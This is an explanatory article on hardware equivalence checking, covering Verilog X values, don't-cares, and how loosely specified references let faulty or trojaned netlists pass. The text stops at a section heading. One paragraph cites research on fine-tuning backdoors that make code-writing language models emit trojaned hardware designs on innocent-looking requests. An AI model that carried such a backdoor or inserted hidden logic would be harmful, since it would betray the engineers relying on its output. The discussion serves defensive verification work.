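# Don't-care conditions, unknown values and unspecified behavior as blind spots of hardware equivalence checks

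## How a chip design is written, synthesized and checked against a reference

Hardware equivalence checking uses mathematical proof to establish that two descriptions of a digital circuit behave alike. A chip design passes through several forms between written specification and silicon, and engineers run an equivalence check after a conversion to make sure that the new form still does what the old one did. Property checking, a related technique, tests a single design against rules that engineers have written. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) puts verification of all kinds at 60 to 70 percent of a chip's development cost and schedule.

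Neither technique covers everything a circuit does. Designers deliberately leave some behavior unspecified. An output may take any value in a cycle when no other part of the chip reads it, and a register may hold any value when the power comes on. An output value that the designer leaves open for some input or state is called a don't-care. Leaving it open usually makes the circuit smaller, but it can also let a check accept behavior without examining it, including behavior that an attacker has added.

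### From Verilog to gates

A digital circuit computes with signals that are either 0 or 1. Logic gates combine these signals. An AND gate outputs 1 when all its inputs are 1. Gates have no memory, so designers add registers, which store bits. A clock signal alternates steadily between 0 and 1, and each time it rises, every register copies the value at its input and holds it until the next rise. The time from one rise to the next is a clock cycle. Because a register's contents at power-on are unpredictable, most designs have a reset signal that forces chosen registers to known values.

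Most designers write code at the register-transfer level (RTL), usually in the language Verilog, instead of drawing the gates themselves. The code specifies how registers are updated at each clock cycle. The following module keeps the running parity of a stream of bits. Its register `q` holds 1 when an odd number of 1s has arrived on the input `d` since the last reset.

```verilog
module parity (clk, reset, d, q);
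  input clk, reset, d;
  output reg q;
  always @(posedge clk)
    if (reset) q <= 1'b0;
    else       q <= q ^ d;
endmodule
```

`posedge clk` means "at each rise of the clock", and `1'b0` is a one-bit zero. `^` is exclusive-or (XOR), which gives 1 when its two inputs differ. So `q` goes to 0 on reset, and otherwise it flips when `d` is 1 and keeps its value when `d` is 0.

A synthesis tool translates RTL into a netlist, the network of logic gates and registers that will carry out the code. For the parity module it might produce this:

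```verilog
or   g1 (n1, q, d);
nand g2 (n2, q, d);
not  g3 (n3, reset);
and  g4 (n4, n1, n2, n3);
dff  r1 (.Q(q), .D(n4), .CK(clk));
```

Each of the first four lines is a gate, with its output named first. The OR gate gives 1 when at least one of `q` and `d` is 1, and the NAND gate gives 0 only when both are 1, so both gates give 1 exactly when `q` and `d` differ. The last line is the register. Other tools then arrange the gates and wires into a physical layout for the factory.

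Even at this size, the netlist looks little like the RTL. Engineers do most of their testing on the RTL. Feng, Gutierrez and colleagues point out in *Using Model Checking to Prove Constraints of Combinational Equivalence Checking* that if the netlist behaves differently, those test results no longer apply to the chip. Engineers therefore compare the two, with the RTL as the reference (the trusted design) and the netlist as the implementation (the design being judged against it).

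### The combinational check

The most common comparison is the combinational equivalence check, which avoids reasoning about time. The tool pairs each register in the reference with one in the implementation, typically by name, and cuts both designs at the registers. It then treats a register's present value as an extra input, free to be 0 or 1, and the value about to enter the register as an extra output. Only gate logic remains between the cuts. The gates that feed one register or one output form its logic cone, and the tool has to prove that each cone in the reference computes the same function as the matching cone in the implementation. If every pair agrees, two designs that start with the same values in their paired registers will still have the same values after one cycle, and so after any number of cycles.

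To compare two cones, the tool builds a miter, a circuit that feeds two designs the same inputs and outputs 1 when their outputs differ. *Improvements to Combinational Equivalence Checking*, by Mishchenko, Chatterjee and colleagues, joins the same-named inputs of the two designs, feeds each pair of corresponding outputs into an XOR gate, and ORs the results into a single wire. The designs are equivalent exactly when that wire is 0 for every input. *Hardware Equivalence and Property Verification* (Jiang and Villa, 2009) credits the construction to Brand's *Verification of large synthesized designs* (1993), and *Miter-Aware LUT Mapping* (2026) describes it as still the standard approach.

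The parity module is small enough to check by hand. It has one register and therefore one cone to compare, the logic that computes the next value of `q`. When `reset` is 1, both versions load 0. When `reset` is 0, the remaining inputs are the present value of `q` and the incoming bit `d`. The table also includes a faulty netlist that is missing the NAND gate.

| `q` `d` | Reference: `q` XOR `d` | Netlist: OR and NAND | Miter for the netlist | Faulty netlist: OR only | Miter for the faulty netlist |
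|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 (agree) | 0 | 0 (agree) |
| 01 | 1 | 1 | 0 (agree) | 1 | 0 (agree) |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 (agree) | 1 | 0 (agree) |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 (agree) | 1 | 1 (differ) |

The miter's output is always 0 for the correct netlist, but it becomes 1 for the faulty one when `q` and `d` are both 1. The designer can replay this counterexample to find the mistake.

A table has four rows for two inputs but about a billion billion for sixty, so tools instead use a satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that either finds values that make a logical formula true or proves that none exist. The tool first rewrites every gate as short conditions called clauses. For a gate c = a AND b these are (NOT c OR a), (NOT c OR b) and (NOT a OR NOT b OR c), which all hold exactly when c has the value the gate would give it. The tool then adds the condition that the miter's output is 1. The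 result is either "satisfiable", with a counterexample, or "unsatisfiable", which means that the two cones are equivalent.

The proof for the parity cone is by contradiction. Suppose the miter outputs 1, meaning that the reference and the netlist disagree. If the reference gives 1, then `q` and `d` differ, so the OR and the NAND both output 1, and the netlist gives 1. If the reference gives 0, then `q` and `d` are equal. The OR outputs 0 when both are 0, and the NAND outputs 0 when both are 1, so the netlist gives 0 in either case. Both values of the reference therefore contradict the supposition. A solver works in much the same way, but it handles millions of clauses and records each dead end to avoid repeating it.

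YosysHQ's *Getting Started*, the guide to an open-source checker called EQY, gives a more realistic example by comparing two versions of a small processor. The original has a separate circuit for each shift instruction, while the revision uses one circuit for all of them. The revision also has a planted bug that makes it read six bits of the shift distance where the processor's instruction set allows five. EQY split the comparison into 44 parts, failed to prove one of them, and returned an input on which the revised processor shifts a number by 34 places instead of 2 and gets zero. The run took 18 seconds. With the bug removed, all 44 parts passed. Commercial tools for comparing RTL with a netlist include Synopsys Formality and Cadence Conformal, which *EquivFusion* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists alongside EQY and another open-source program, ABC.

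Combinational equivalence checking is coNP-complete, so no known method solves every instance in reasonable time. Jiang and Villa explain that tools have still handled circuits of several million gates, because synthesis usually leaves much of the structure intact and the solver can check matching internal points one after another. Arithmetic circuits are the usual exception.

Treating registers as free inputs can cause false mismatches, as Feng and colleagues illustrate with a toy circuit. A four-bit register is fed by logic that always produces one 1 and three 0s. The RTL outputs the register's value when it has this form and 1111 otherwise, while the netlist always outputs the register's value. The two behave identically in use, but the check reports a mismatch at 1011, a value that the register never holds. Designers at AMD, where Feng and Gutierrez worked, dealt with such false alarms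 by giving the tool an assumption, a condition on inputs or states that it accepts without proof.

### Sequential checks and property checks

A sequential equivalence check compares the outputs of the two designs cycle by cycle, for every possible input sequence from a chosen starting state, without pairing their registers.

A second version of the parity module could have a register `p` that resets to 1 instead of 0, follows the same rule (`p ^ d`), and drives the output through an inverter. A combinational check that pairs `p` with `q` value for value fails because the two registers load opposite values on reset. A sequential check tracks the pair (`q`, `p`), which starts at (0, 1). A 1 on `d` flips both registers, giving (1, 0), and another 1 flips them back. The outputs would differ only at (0, 0) and (1, 1), which no input sequence can reach, so the designs are equivalent. Jiang and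 Villa call the circuit that combines both designs a product machine. Equivalence depends on which of its states are reachable, that is, which combinations of register values it can enter from an allowed starting state.

Engineers need this kind of check when they move logic from one clock cycle to another. *RTL2RTL Formal Equivalence* (KiranKumar, Gupta and Bindumadhava, 2014) describes graphics designs at Intel in which a long calculation between two registers was too slow for the clock, so the designers moved part of it past a register into the next cycle. The final results stayed the same, but the register in the middle now held different values, so a combinational check cannot match it to its counterpart in the original design.

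Sequential equivalence checking takes more computation than combinational checking. The problem is PSPACE-complete, and so widely believed to be harder, and the two designs share less structure that a tool can exploit. Baumgartner, Mony and colleagues report in *Scalable Sequential Equivalence Checking across Arbitrary Design Transformations* that IBM's tool handled designs with tens of thousands of registers and more. Each comparison in the tool ends in a proof, a mismatch, or an unsolved result that may guarantee agreement only for some number of cycles. Zhu and colleagues reduce the computation by checking only a number of cycles fixed in advance. They copy the logic once per cycle and check the copies as a single large combinational circuit.

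Companies have used sequential and combinational checks differently. Feng and colleagues considered sequential checks impractical for whole AMD processors, and AMD's design rules kept the registers in one-to-one correspondence so that a combinational check was enough. IBM ran sequential checks between successive hand-optimized versions of the source code, then used a combinational check to compare the optimized source with the gates and transistors.

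Property checking needs only one design. According to Jiang and Villa, equivalence checking is about whether a design still matches its previous stage, while property checking is about whether "what I designed" is "what I wanted". Engineers write the required behavior as assertions, and a program called a model checker searches the reachable states for a violation. For the parity module, they might require that `q` be 0 in the cycle after a reset, and that `q` keep its value whenever `reset` and `d` are both 0.

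The module satisfies both rules, but so do a circuit whose output is stuck at 0 and one that copies an unrelated wire into `q` whenever `d` is 1 and `reset` is 0, because neither rule covers that case. Zheng and colleagues warn about the same gap on a larger scale, where assertions and proofs can satisfy every available check without capturing the design's full intent. An equivalence check is usually much stricter, since the reference supplies a required value for nearly every situation. But if the trusted RTL has a flaw, synthesis carries it into the netlist, and the check passes because the two agree.

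### Hardware trojans and the limits of a pass

A hardware trojan is malicious logic added to a hardware design, which might leak an encryption key or shut a system down. Fern (2016), in *Verification Techniques for Hardware Security*, describes the stages at which someone could insert one. An outside supplier can hide it in a ready-made block of RTL, and a disloyal employee can write it into the code or alter the netlist later. A malicious synthesis or layout tool can also insert it. A trojan can also be added during fabrication, but comparing design files cannot detect that.

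AI models that write RTL can also introduce trojans. *RTLGuard* (Rezakhani, Azar and Kamali, 2026) considers an attacker, possibly the model's own provider, who plants a backdoor during fine-tuning so that an innocent-looking request makes the model produce a design containing a trojan. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) tested such attacks on three code-writing models, and they succeeded 89 percent of the time on average before a defense was applied. A check of the design therefore cannot rely on assurances from the generator, meaning the AI model or tool that writes or rewrites the design.

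An equivalence check is a strong defense against many trojans. Attackers commonly hide a trojan behind a rare trigger, such as a counter that waits thousands of cycles or one particular value on a bus, and ordinary simulation may never activate it. If the reference is clean and the trojan changes any value that the reference specifies, the miter has a satisfying input, however rare, and a SAT solver can find it without relying on chance.

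That argument fails where the reference leaves behavior undefined. YosysHQ's *Equivalence and X-Propagation* says a plain miter is enough to check equivalence when the circuit has no don't-care values and every register starts at a fixed value. Few real designs meet this condition. Fern gives the example of a queue that outputs stored data when a read signal is 1. The specification doesn't define the output when the read signal is 0 or when nothing has ever been stored, and engineers will probably never test those cases, since they expect the rest of the chip to ignore the output in those cycles. Fern argues that nobody can write down the correct value of every signal in every cycle for a chip with billions of transistors. A passing check covers only what the reference or the properties constrain, which leaves open what the rest of the circuit could contain and who could detect it.

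## What X means to simulators, synthesis tools and formal tools

Verilog designers usually mark unspecified behavior with X. A Verilog signal can take four values: 0, 1, Z (a wire that nothing is driving) and X. Silicon has no X, since a wire in a working chip settles at 0 or 1. Piper and Vimjam explain in *X-Propagation Woes* that X is an abstraction that different tools interpret differently.

### Three readings of one symbol

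A simulator runs a design on chosen inputs and computes its signals cycle by cycle. It treats X as "unknown" and combines it with other values by fixed rules. 0 AND X is 0, because an AND gate with one 0 input outputs 0 whatever the other input is. 1 AND X is X, 1 OR X is 1, and NOT X is X. In *The Dangers of Living with an X*, Turpin (2003) of ARM stresses that X is a separate symbol with no direct relationship to 0 and 1. The simulator passes this symbol along without tracking the two values it might stand for.

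When a designer assigns X, a synthesis tool treats it as a don't-care and picks whichever value makes the logic smaller. One X in the code can cover many input combinations, and the tool may pick a different value for each.

Formal tools (equivalence checkers and model checkers) can treat each X as a free variable and search for values that make the check fail. If the check passes, the result holds for every way of replacing the Xs with 0s and 1s. Turpin considers this the ideal meaning of X, because it covers any netlist that synthesis might produce. Not every tool works this way by default, and equivalence checkers have several modes that differ in which design's Xs they vary.

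One line of code shows the three readings:

```verilog
assign y = read ? d : 1'bx;
```

The output `y` equals `d` when `read` is 1 and is unspecified when `read` is 0. In the unspecified case, a simulator shows X, and a formal tool tries both 0 and 1. A synthesis tool can let `y` equal `d` there too, which reduces the line to a wire from `d` to `y`. The chip then outputs `d` in every cycle, even when `read` is 0.

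### Where an X comes from

Sutherland's *I'm Still In Love With My X!* lists eleven sources of X in simulation, including unconnected inputs, two outputs driving one wire to opposite values, reads beyond the end of an array, timing violations, and test programs that feed in X on purpose. For equivalence checking, the main distinction is between an X that the designer wrote and an X in a register with no starting value.

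Synthesis replaces an X written in the source code with a value the tool picks. Every chip made from the resulting netlist responds to the same input in the same way, and simulating the netlist will show which value the tool picked. Synthesizing the design again can change that value. Turpin warns that a bug can stay hidden in a mature design for years until a new release of the synthesis tool picks the other value.

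A simulator starts an uninitialized register at X and keeps it there until a reset or a known input replaces it. This X isn't written in the code, so synthesis can't remove it. In hardware, the register powers up at 0 or 1, and the value can differ between chips and between power-ons. Piper and Vimjam call uninitialized storage the most common source of X. Designers accept it because running a reset wire to every register takes up space on the chip. Switching off idle blocks to save power can bring these Xs back during operation.

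### X-optimism and X-pessimism

X-optimism occurs when a simulator turns an unknown into a definite value that the hardware might not have. The usual cause is an `if` statement:

```verilog
if (sel) y = a;
else     y = b;
```

When `sel` is X, the simulator takes the `else` branch. If `a` is 1 and `b` is 0, it reports `y` as 0, although a chip in which `sel` has settled at 1 would output 1. Accellera, the industry body that developed Verilog's successor SystemVerilog, prescribes this behavior in *Changes to text in section 8.4 of SystemVerilog LRM version 3.1a*, which treats an `if` condition as false when it evaluates to 0 or X. *if-else*, a message to the standards committee, calls the treatment of unknown conditions rather arbitrary, and *Case-statement-problems*, part of the documentation for the formal verification toolkit VL2014, calls it "deeply troubling".

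Verilog also has a conditional operator, `sel ? a : b`, which handles the same situation better. When `sel` is unknown, it compares `a` and `b` bit by bit, keeps the bits that agree and returns X for the rest. A forum answer, *Ternary operator vs if else*, explains that `if` cannot do the same because its branches may contain unrelated statements, whereas the operator has two values of one type to merge.

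In Sutherland's example, this hides a serious bug. A program counter loads a new address when its input `loadN` is 0 and otherwise counts up by one. A designer reuses it in a processor that never needs to load an address, and leaves `loadN` and the address input unconnected. The counter counts correctly in simulation because the unknown `loadN` always leads to the `else` branch, but in silicon the floating wire may read as 0, and the counter then loads an unpredictable address in every cycle.

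Sutherland uses "X-optimism" more broadly, for any operation that turns an X into a 0 or 1. That includes 0 AND X giving 0, which is correct and often necessary. Some registers reset through an AND gate that forces their input to 0. If the gate output X instead, these registers would stay at X in simulation.

X-pessimism is the opposite error, in which the simulator reports an unknown although the hardware would have a definite value. The shortest example is Turpin's:

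```verilog
assign b = a & ~a;
```

`b` is 0 whether `a` is 0 or 1. But when `a` is X, the simulator computes `~a` as X and then X AND X as X, because it does not track that the two Xs are opposites. A formal tool keeps `a` as one variable throughout and finds that `b` is always 0. The same loss of information can lock up a whole simulation, as with the clock divider Sutherland describes, a register that loads the inverse of its own value each cycle. In hardware it alternates between 0 and 1 from either starting value, but in simulation it stays at X.

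Pessimism wastes engineers' time on false alarms, while optimism can hide real bugs. Turpin considers optimism the worse of the two, whereas Sutherland finds each useful in some situations and neither right for all. They can also combine, as in another of Turpin's examples:

```verilog
assign w1 = i1 ? 1'b1 : 1'bx;
assign w2 = ~w1;
always @(*)
  if (i1)      out = 2'b00;
  else if (w1) out = 2'b01;
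  else if (w2) out = 2'b10;
  else         out = 2'b11;
```

When `i1` is 0, both `w1` and `w2` are X in simulation, so both conditions count as false and `out` becomes 11. No chip can produce that value, because `w2` is always the inverse of `w1`, so one condition must be true. A real chip outputs 01 or 10, depending on how synthesis fills in the X, and the simulation shows neither. Coverage tools, which record which lines of code a test has run, would list the impossible branch as tested and the two possible ones as untested.

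### Missing defaults and `casex`

A `case` statement compares a value with a list of alternatives. Turpin uses one to describe an AND gate:

```verilog
always @(*)
  case (w1)
    2'b11:               o1 = 1'b1;
    2'b00, 2'b01, 2'b10: o1 = 1'b0;
  endcase
```

The list covers all four combinations of 0 and 1, and synthesis produces an ordinary AND gate. In simulation, however, `case` compares symbols literally, so a `w1` of 0X matches none of the four. There is no default line, so `o1` keeps its previous value. The code then behaves like a latch, a storage element that holds its output without a clock. If `w1` goes from 11 to 0X, the simulation leaves `o1` at 1, while the AND gate outputs 0 because one of its inputs is 0.

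Every netlist differs from the simulation here, whichever value the unknown bit takes. An equivalence checker cannot report the difference in any mode, because it applies only 0s and 1s to the inputs, and the code and the gate agree on those. Turpin's remedy is a default line that assigns X. This is pessimistic for 0X, but it keeps the unknown visible. A default of 0 would be right for 0X but wrong for 1X, where the gate's output really is uncertain.

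The `casex` statement lets designers write patterns in which some bits match anything. In *Standard Gotchas*, Sutherland and Mills describe an instruction decoder whose first pattern is `0???`, which matches any four-bit instruction that starts with 0. The decoder's last line reports an error for invalid instructions. But `casex` also ignores X bits in the value under test. If a design fault turns the instruction into XXXX, it matches the first pattern, and the simulator decodes it as valid instead of reporting the error.

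Turpin shows how this can defeat a check when a register lies between the X assignment and the logic that reads it. A circuit loads an eight-bit register with either 00000000 or 11XXXXXX, where the designer has left six bits open. A `casex` statement then outputs 1 if the register matches 00XXXXXX, 01100110, 10011001 or 11001100, and 0 otherwise. In simulation, 11XXXXXX always matches 11001100, so the output is 1. In a netlist, the six open bits have fixed values, and 63 of the 64 ways to fill them give an output of 0. A combinational equivalence check treats the register's contents as free inputs, and the two designs have the same output for every combination of 0s and 1s in the register. Even the strictest mode reports a mismatch only on the bits entering the register, which an engineer might dismiss because the output passes.

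Turpin's advice is never to use `casex`. SystemVerilog offers a safer form, `case inside`, in which only the pattern can contain ignored bits.

### Turpin's circuit

The most instructive example in Turpin's paper has two inputs and two outputs, and no registers:

```verilog
always @(*)
  case ({i1, i2})
    2'b11:   o1 = 1'b1;
    2'b10:   o1 = 1'b0;
    default: o1 = 1'bx;
  endcase

always @(*)
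  if (o1) o2 = 1'b0;
  else    o2 = i2;
```

The default line leaves `o1` unspecified when `i1` is 0. The second block sets `o2` to 0 when `o1` is 1 and to `i2` otherwise.

Synthesis can choose the value of `o1` independently for inputs 00 and 01, which allows four different netlists. The table lists `o1` and `o2`, in that order, for the RTL simulation and each netlist.

| `i1` `i2` | RTL simulation | Netlist A: `o1` = `i1` AND `i2` | Netlist B: `o1` = `i2` | Netlist C: `o1` = 1 when `i1` equals `i2` | Netlist D: `o1` = (NOT `i1`) OR `i2` |
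|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | X, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 01 | X, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 10 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 11 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

Suppose an engineer runs a simple test to confirm that each output can be both 0 and 1. In the RTL simulation, `o2` passes because it becomes 1 for input 01. It becomes 1 only because the simulator treats the unknown `o1` as false (X-optimism) and copies `i2` to `o2`. This matches netlists A and C, but in netlists B and D, `o1` is 1 for that input and `o2` is stuck at 0.

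The output `o2` can be 1 only when `i2` is 1 and `o1` is 0. Inputs 00 and 10 have `i2` at 0, and input 11 has `o1` at 1, so only input 01 can make `o2` 1. Whether `o2` ever changes therefore depends on a value that the designer declared unimportant. More simulation of the RTL would not help, since the test has already tried every possible input.

Synthesis tools look for the smallest circuit, so they are likely to produce netlist B, one of the two bad netlists among the four. It needs no logic, only a wire from `i2` to `o1` and a constant 0 for `o2`. Turpin gives it as the result of running the code through Synopsys's synthesis tool. Equivalence checkers in their default mode accept it because the reference allows either value of `o1`.

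The synthesis tool behaved correctly here, but the designer left the value of `o1` open while another part of the design was reading it. Turpin therefore recommends treating every don't-care as a "don't-know" until someone proves that the design can never reach it.

### Whether designers should use X at all

Designers usually write X to get smaller logic. Suppose, for example, that a selector has three data inputs and three select wires, exactly one of which should be 1 at any time. If the designer assigns X to the output for the other five select combinations, the circuit only needs to AND each data input with its own select wire and OR the three results. If the output had to be 0 in those five cases, the circuit would also have to check, for each data input, that the other two select wires are 0.

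Turpin found that don't-cares don't always make a circuit smaller. Given this selector as a `case` statement with an X default, Synopsys's tool used a don't-care badly and produced extra gates. Synopsys fixed the problem in one of its two compilers. Turpin also argues that a smaller circuit is rarely worth the risk of an undetectable bug. Xs also slow down formal tools, which have to try both values of each X. When ARM replaced more than 5,500 Xs in its ARM1136 processor core with fixed values, the time for one automatic check fell from a weekend to under two hours.

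A designer can also use X as an alarm by assigning it in a situation that should never occur, such as an unused setting of a selector or a case that the code fails to handle. If the situation occurs in simulation, the X may spread to an output where an engineer will notice it. Turpin objects that an optimistic `if` may absorb the X along the way, and prefers an assertion, which stops the simulation where the problem occurs.

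Sutherland, writing about a decade later, defends X against proposals to simulate with only 0 and 1. Sutherland argues that an X marks an ambiguity engineers should investigate, and that "your X just might be your best friend". To show the danger of removing X, Sutherland rewrites the program counter with two-valued signals. The unconnected `loadN` then becomes a constant 0, and the counter loads 0 in every cycle. This example doesn't support the argument very well, because a counter stuck at 0 is easy to notice, whereas the four-valued version counted correctly and hid the bug.

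The four-valued version does better once it includes an assertion that reports an error whenever `loadN` is X. Sutherland recommends putting such assertions on every `if` and `case` condition. Turpin recommends similar checks but warns that adding them throughout an existing design can produce a huge number of errors, 99.9 percent of them false alarms. To reduce these, Turpin suggests checking a signal only in cycles when something reads it, or reporting an X only if the signal previously had a definite value.

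They also disagree about coding style. Turpin would replace `if` with the conditional operator in logic between registers. Sutherland objects that nested conditional operators are hard to read and that the operator can itself be optimistic. A condition several bits wide counts as true if any bit is 1, even when the other bits are unknown.

Their main positions are compatible, however. Sutherland wants to keep X as a warning in simulation, while Turpin wants designers to stop letting synthesis tools choose values in situations that can occur. Turpin would keep Xs that are provably unreachable and defaults that only pass on an incoming unknown. A team could follow both by simulating with four values and removing every reachable don't-care. Turpin's concern bears more directly on equivalence checking, since an assertion in simulation fires only on inputs that someone has tried.

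### What has changed since 2003

SystemVerilog has added several features that Turpin hoped for, including two-valued data types, built-in assertions, and the keywords `unique` and `priority`, which make a simulator warn when no branch of a decision applies. It has not changed the rule for `if`. Sutherland's wish list included Turpin's proposed pattern symbol, which would match 0 or 1 but not X, and new kinds of code block in which an unknown condition would produce unknown results. Neither is in the current standard, IEEE 1800-2023. Rich's *What's Next for SystemVerilog in the Upcoming IEEE 1800 standard* describes that revision as mainly clarifying unclear specifications, with a few enhancements.

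Simulators have changed more than the language. Some commercial ones now offer settings that propagate X more strictly than the standard requires. The popular open-source simulator Verilator works mostly with two values. According to its manual page *Input Languages*, it replaces an assigned X with a constant, which can be random but stays the same throughout a run. On Turpin's circuit, a run with the constant 0 behaves like netlist A, and a run with the constant 1 behaves like netlist D and reveals that `o2` is stuck. No run behaves like netlist B or C, which need different values for inputs 00 and 01. According to the manual, comparisons with X are also always false in Verilator, so code that uses them to look for uninitialized signals never finds any.

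Verilator's developers are now adding the missing X and Z values. Antmicro's *Initial support for four state logic in Verilator* (2026) describes an experimental option, off by default, that stores each four-valued signal as two ordinary bits. One bit holds the value, and the other marks it as X or Z. In July 2026, CHIPS Alliance's *Initial implementation of four-state logic in the open source Verilator RTL simulator* (2026) described this as a first milestone, with support for arrays and queues under way. Users will gain the warnings that Sutherland values, but a four-valued mode that follows the standard will also treat an unknown `if` condition as false and show `o2` toggling in Turpin's circuit.

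## What "equivalent" means when the reference leaves outputs open

A simulator can display an X and leave the engineer to interpret it, but an equivalence checker needs a rule for whether an X in one design matches a 0, a 1 or an X in the other. Tools have used several such rules, and the same pair of designs can pass under one and fail under another.

### Three relations between sets of allowed values

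For a given input, each output of a design has a set of allowed values. The set is {0} or {1} when the design fixes the output, and {0,1} when it leaves the output open. A combinational check cuts both designs at their registers, so "input" here includes the current register values, and "output" includes the values about to enter the registers.

For example, in the line `assign y = read ? d : 1'bx;`, the set for `y` contains only the value of `d` when `read` is 1. When `read` is 0, the set is {0,1} whatever `d` is.

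Let R(v) be the set of values the reference allows for an output at input v, and let I(v) be the implementation's set for the same output and input. A check passes if a chosen relation between R(v) and I(v) holds for every output and every input.

- In a consistency check, I(v) must lie within R(v). The implementation may take any value that the reference allows.
- In an equality check, I(v) must be the same as R(v). The implementation must leave open exactly what the reference leaves open.
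- In a two-sided don't-care check, I(v) and R(v) must have at least one value in common. An X on either side then matches anything.

| Reference | Implementation | Consistency check | Equality check | Two-sided don't-care check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | pass | pass | pass |
| 0 | 1 | fail | fail | fail |
| 0 | X | fail | fail | pass |
| X | 0 | pass | fail | pass |
| X | X | pass | pass | pass |

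Swapping 0 and 1 gives the remaining four cases. Of the nine possible pairs, the equality check accepts three, the consistency check five and the two-sided check seven. If neither design contains an X, every set has one member and all three checks give the same result as a plain miter.

When the implementation has no Xs, the consistency check matches a standard definition from synthesis research. *SAT-Based Complete Don't-Care Computation for Network Optimization* (Mishchenko and Brayton, 2007) says that a function implements a partly specified one if some choice of 0 or 1 for each don't-care produces it.

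`y` has two don't-cares, because `d` can be 0 or 1 while `read` is 0. Four implementations therefore pass: those that output 0, 1, `d` or the inverse of `d` when `read` is 0. A larger design allows far more, since the choice can depend on any other input or register. With ten bits besides `read` and `d`, 2,048 input combinations have `read` at 0, so 2^2048 different functions pass. The definition doesn't restrict how an implementation chooses among the allowed values.

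### A chain of passes that turns 0 into 1

Under the two-sided check, constant 0 matches X and X matches constant 1, but constant 0 does not match constant 1. The relation is not transitive, so even if each design in a series matches the next, the first and last may not match.

This can happen in an ordinary project. Suppose the original RTL holds an interrupt line at 0 while a block is asleep. An engineer rewriting the block believes that nothing reads the line during sleep and assigns X instead. A two-sided check of the new RTL against the old passes. The synthesis tool then replaces the X with 1, and a check of the netlist against the new RTL also passes. The line is now 1 while the block is asleep, although the original required 0. Teams often use each approved version as the reference for the next comparison, because tools compare similar designs faster, so there may be no direct comparison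 of the netlist with the original.

The mistake is in the first comparison, which accepted an X in place of a 0. Turpin warns against this step and concludes that a checker must never pass an implementation with more reachable don't-cares than its reference. A consistency check would have rejected the rewrite, because {0,1} is not a subset of {0}.

Consistency is transitive. If the netlist's sets lie within the new RTL's sets, and the new RTL's sets lie within the old RTL's, then the netlist's sets also lie within the old RTL's, because each step can only narrow the choice. Equality is also transitive, since no set changes at any step.

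### Why the consistency check has a direction

The consistency check is not symmetric. An implementation may replace an X with a 1, but not a 1 with an X. This suits comparing RTL with a netlist, because synthesis is supposed to choose values for the designer's don't-cares and preserve all other behavior.

YosysHQ describes the one-way relation in its EQY checker as a refinement. Every output sequence of the implementation must be compatible with one that the reference can produce for the same inputs. Any rule that holds for everything the reference can do therefore also holds for the implementation, but a rule that holds for the implementation may not hold for the reference. For example, if synthesis reduces `y` to a wire from `d`, the rule "`y` always equals `d`" holds for the netlist but not for the RTL, which allows any value for `y` when `read` is 0.

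The guarantee covers properties that must always hold, but not claims that something can happen. For example, the RTL allows `y` to be 1 while `d` is 0, but the wire never produces this combination. A test for such an event may pass on the reference and fail on an implementation that passed the equivalence check.

A netlist contains no Xs, so each of its sets has a single member. That member either belongs to the reference's set or doesn't, so the two-sided check and the consistency check always agree on a netlist. They differ only when the implementation is itself RTL with Xs. An equality check, by contrast, rejects a netlist wherever the RTL leaves a compared value open.

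Two netlists can each be consistent with the same reference and still disagree with each other. Netlists A and B of Turpin's two-output circuit both pass against the RTL, but for the input 01, A outputs 0 and 1 while B outputs 1 and 0, so a direct comparison fails.

### What two commercial checkers did in 2003

Turpin used two commercial checkers at ARM, Synopsys Formality and Conformal (then a Verplex product, now Cadence's). Formality checked for consistency by default and offered equality as an option. Conformal treated Xs as don't-cares on both sides.

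ARM noticed Conformal's behavior when comparing a Verilog design with its translation into VHDL, another hardware language. Engineers there could run both checkers on the same pair of designs and compare the results. Turpin reported the problem to Verplex and expected a change in the next version, but noted that the change was not trivial because a badly chosen setting can slow the tool down.

On Turpin's circuit, both defaults accepted netlist B, which Synopsys's synthesis tool had produced. In netlist B, `o1` copies `i2` and `o2` is stuck at 0. The sets of allowed values show why both defaults accepted it.

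| `i1` `i2` | Allowed `o1` | Allowed `o2` | Netlist B | Consistency check | Equality check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | {0,1} | {0} | 0, 0 | pass | fails on `o1` |
| 01 | {0,1} | {0,1} | 1, 0 | pass | fails on `o1` and `o2` |
| 10 | {0} | {0} | 0, 0 | pass | pass |
| 11 | {1} | {0} | 1, 0 | pass | pass |

The equality check finds the problem by turning each X in the reference into an extra input and trying both values. With input 01 and the X set to 0, `o2` is 1 in the reference but 0 in the netlist. Synopsys's manual advised using equality only between two RTL designs, reasoning that netlists have no don't-cares. Turpin says this advice is incorrect, because only the equality check reveals the stuck output in this example.

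But the equality check would also reject the other three possible netlists, including A and C, in which `o2` can change. Every netlist has to fix `o1` for the inputs 00 and 01, and the check reports a mismatch whichever value synthesis picks. The check therefore shows that a don't-care affects an output, but not whether the chosen value is harmful. Turpin still counts the mismatch on `o1` as a bug, because the X is reachable and `o1` computes a different function in each netlist. This seems fair here, since the logic for `o2` uses `o1`. In other designs, the check raises false alarms over Xs that can never occur, because a combinational checker does not determine which register values are reachable.

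The same problem can arise between two versions of the RTL. If an engineer replaces the X with `o1 = i2`, the consistency check accepts the change. The team can still catch the problem by rerunning the simulation on the new code, which will show `o2` stuck at 0.

Even the equality check can miss an X once it has passed through a register. In Turpin's `casex` circuit, six of the eight bits entering a register are open. The checks compare nine values, the output and those eight bits. The consistency check passes all nine. The equality check fails on the six open bits (67 percent of the values) but still passes the output.

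This happens because the check cuts the design at the register, so only 0s and 1s reach the `casex` statement. To confirm this, Turpin considers replacing the six Xs in the RTL with zeros. The simulated output changes, but the logic between the register and the output stays the same, so the output still passes the check. No stricter setting for X removes this limitation, because it comes from checking one cycle at a time.

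Turpin also describes a reference that leaves an output open without any X in the code. Designers can add special comments to a `case` statement to tell the synthesis tool that no two select bits will be 1 together. In one ARM design, the first select bit chose the value 10 and the fourth chose 01. If both bits were 1, the simulator used the first match and output 10, while the netlist combined the two values with an OR and output 11. An equivalence checker can be set to follow the same comments, and it then accepts the difference. ARM found the bug before shipping the design, when it tried to prove that the value never reached 11.

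### Two outputs that share one unknown

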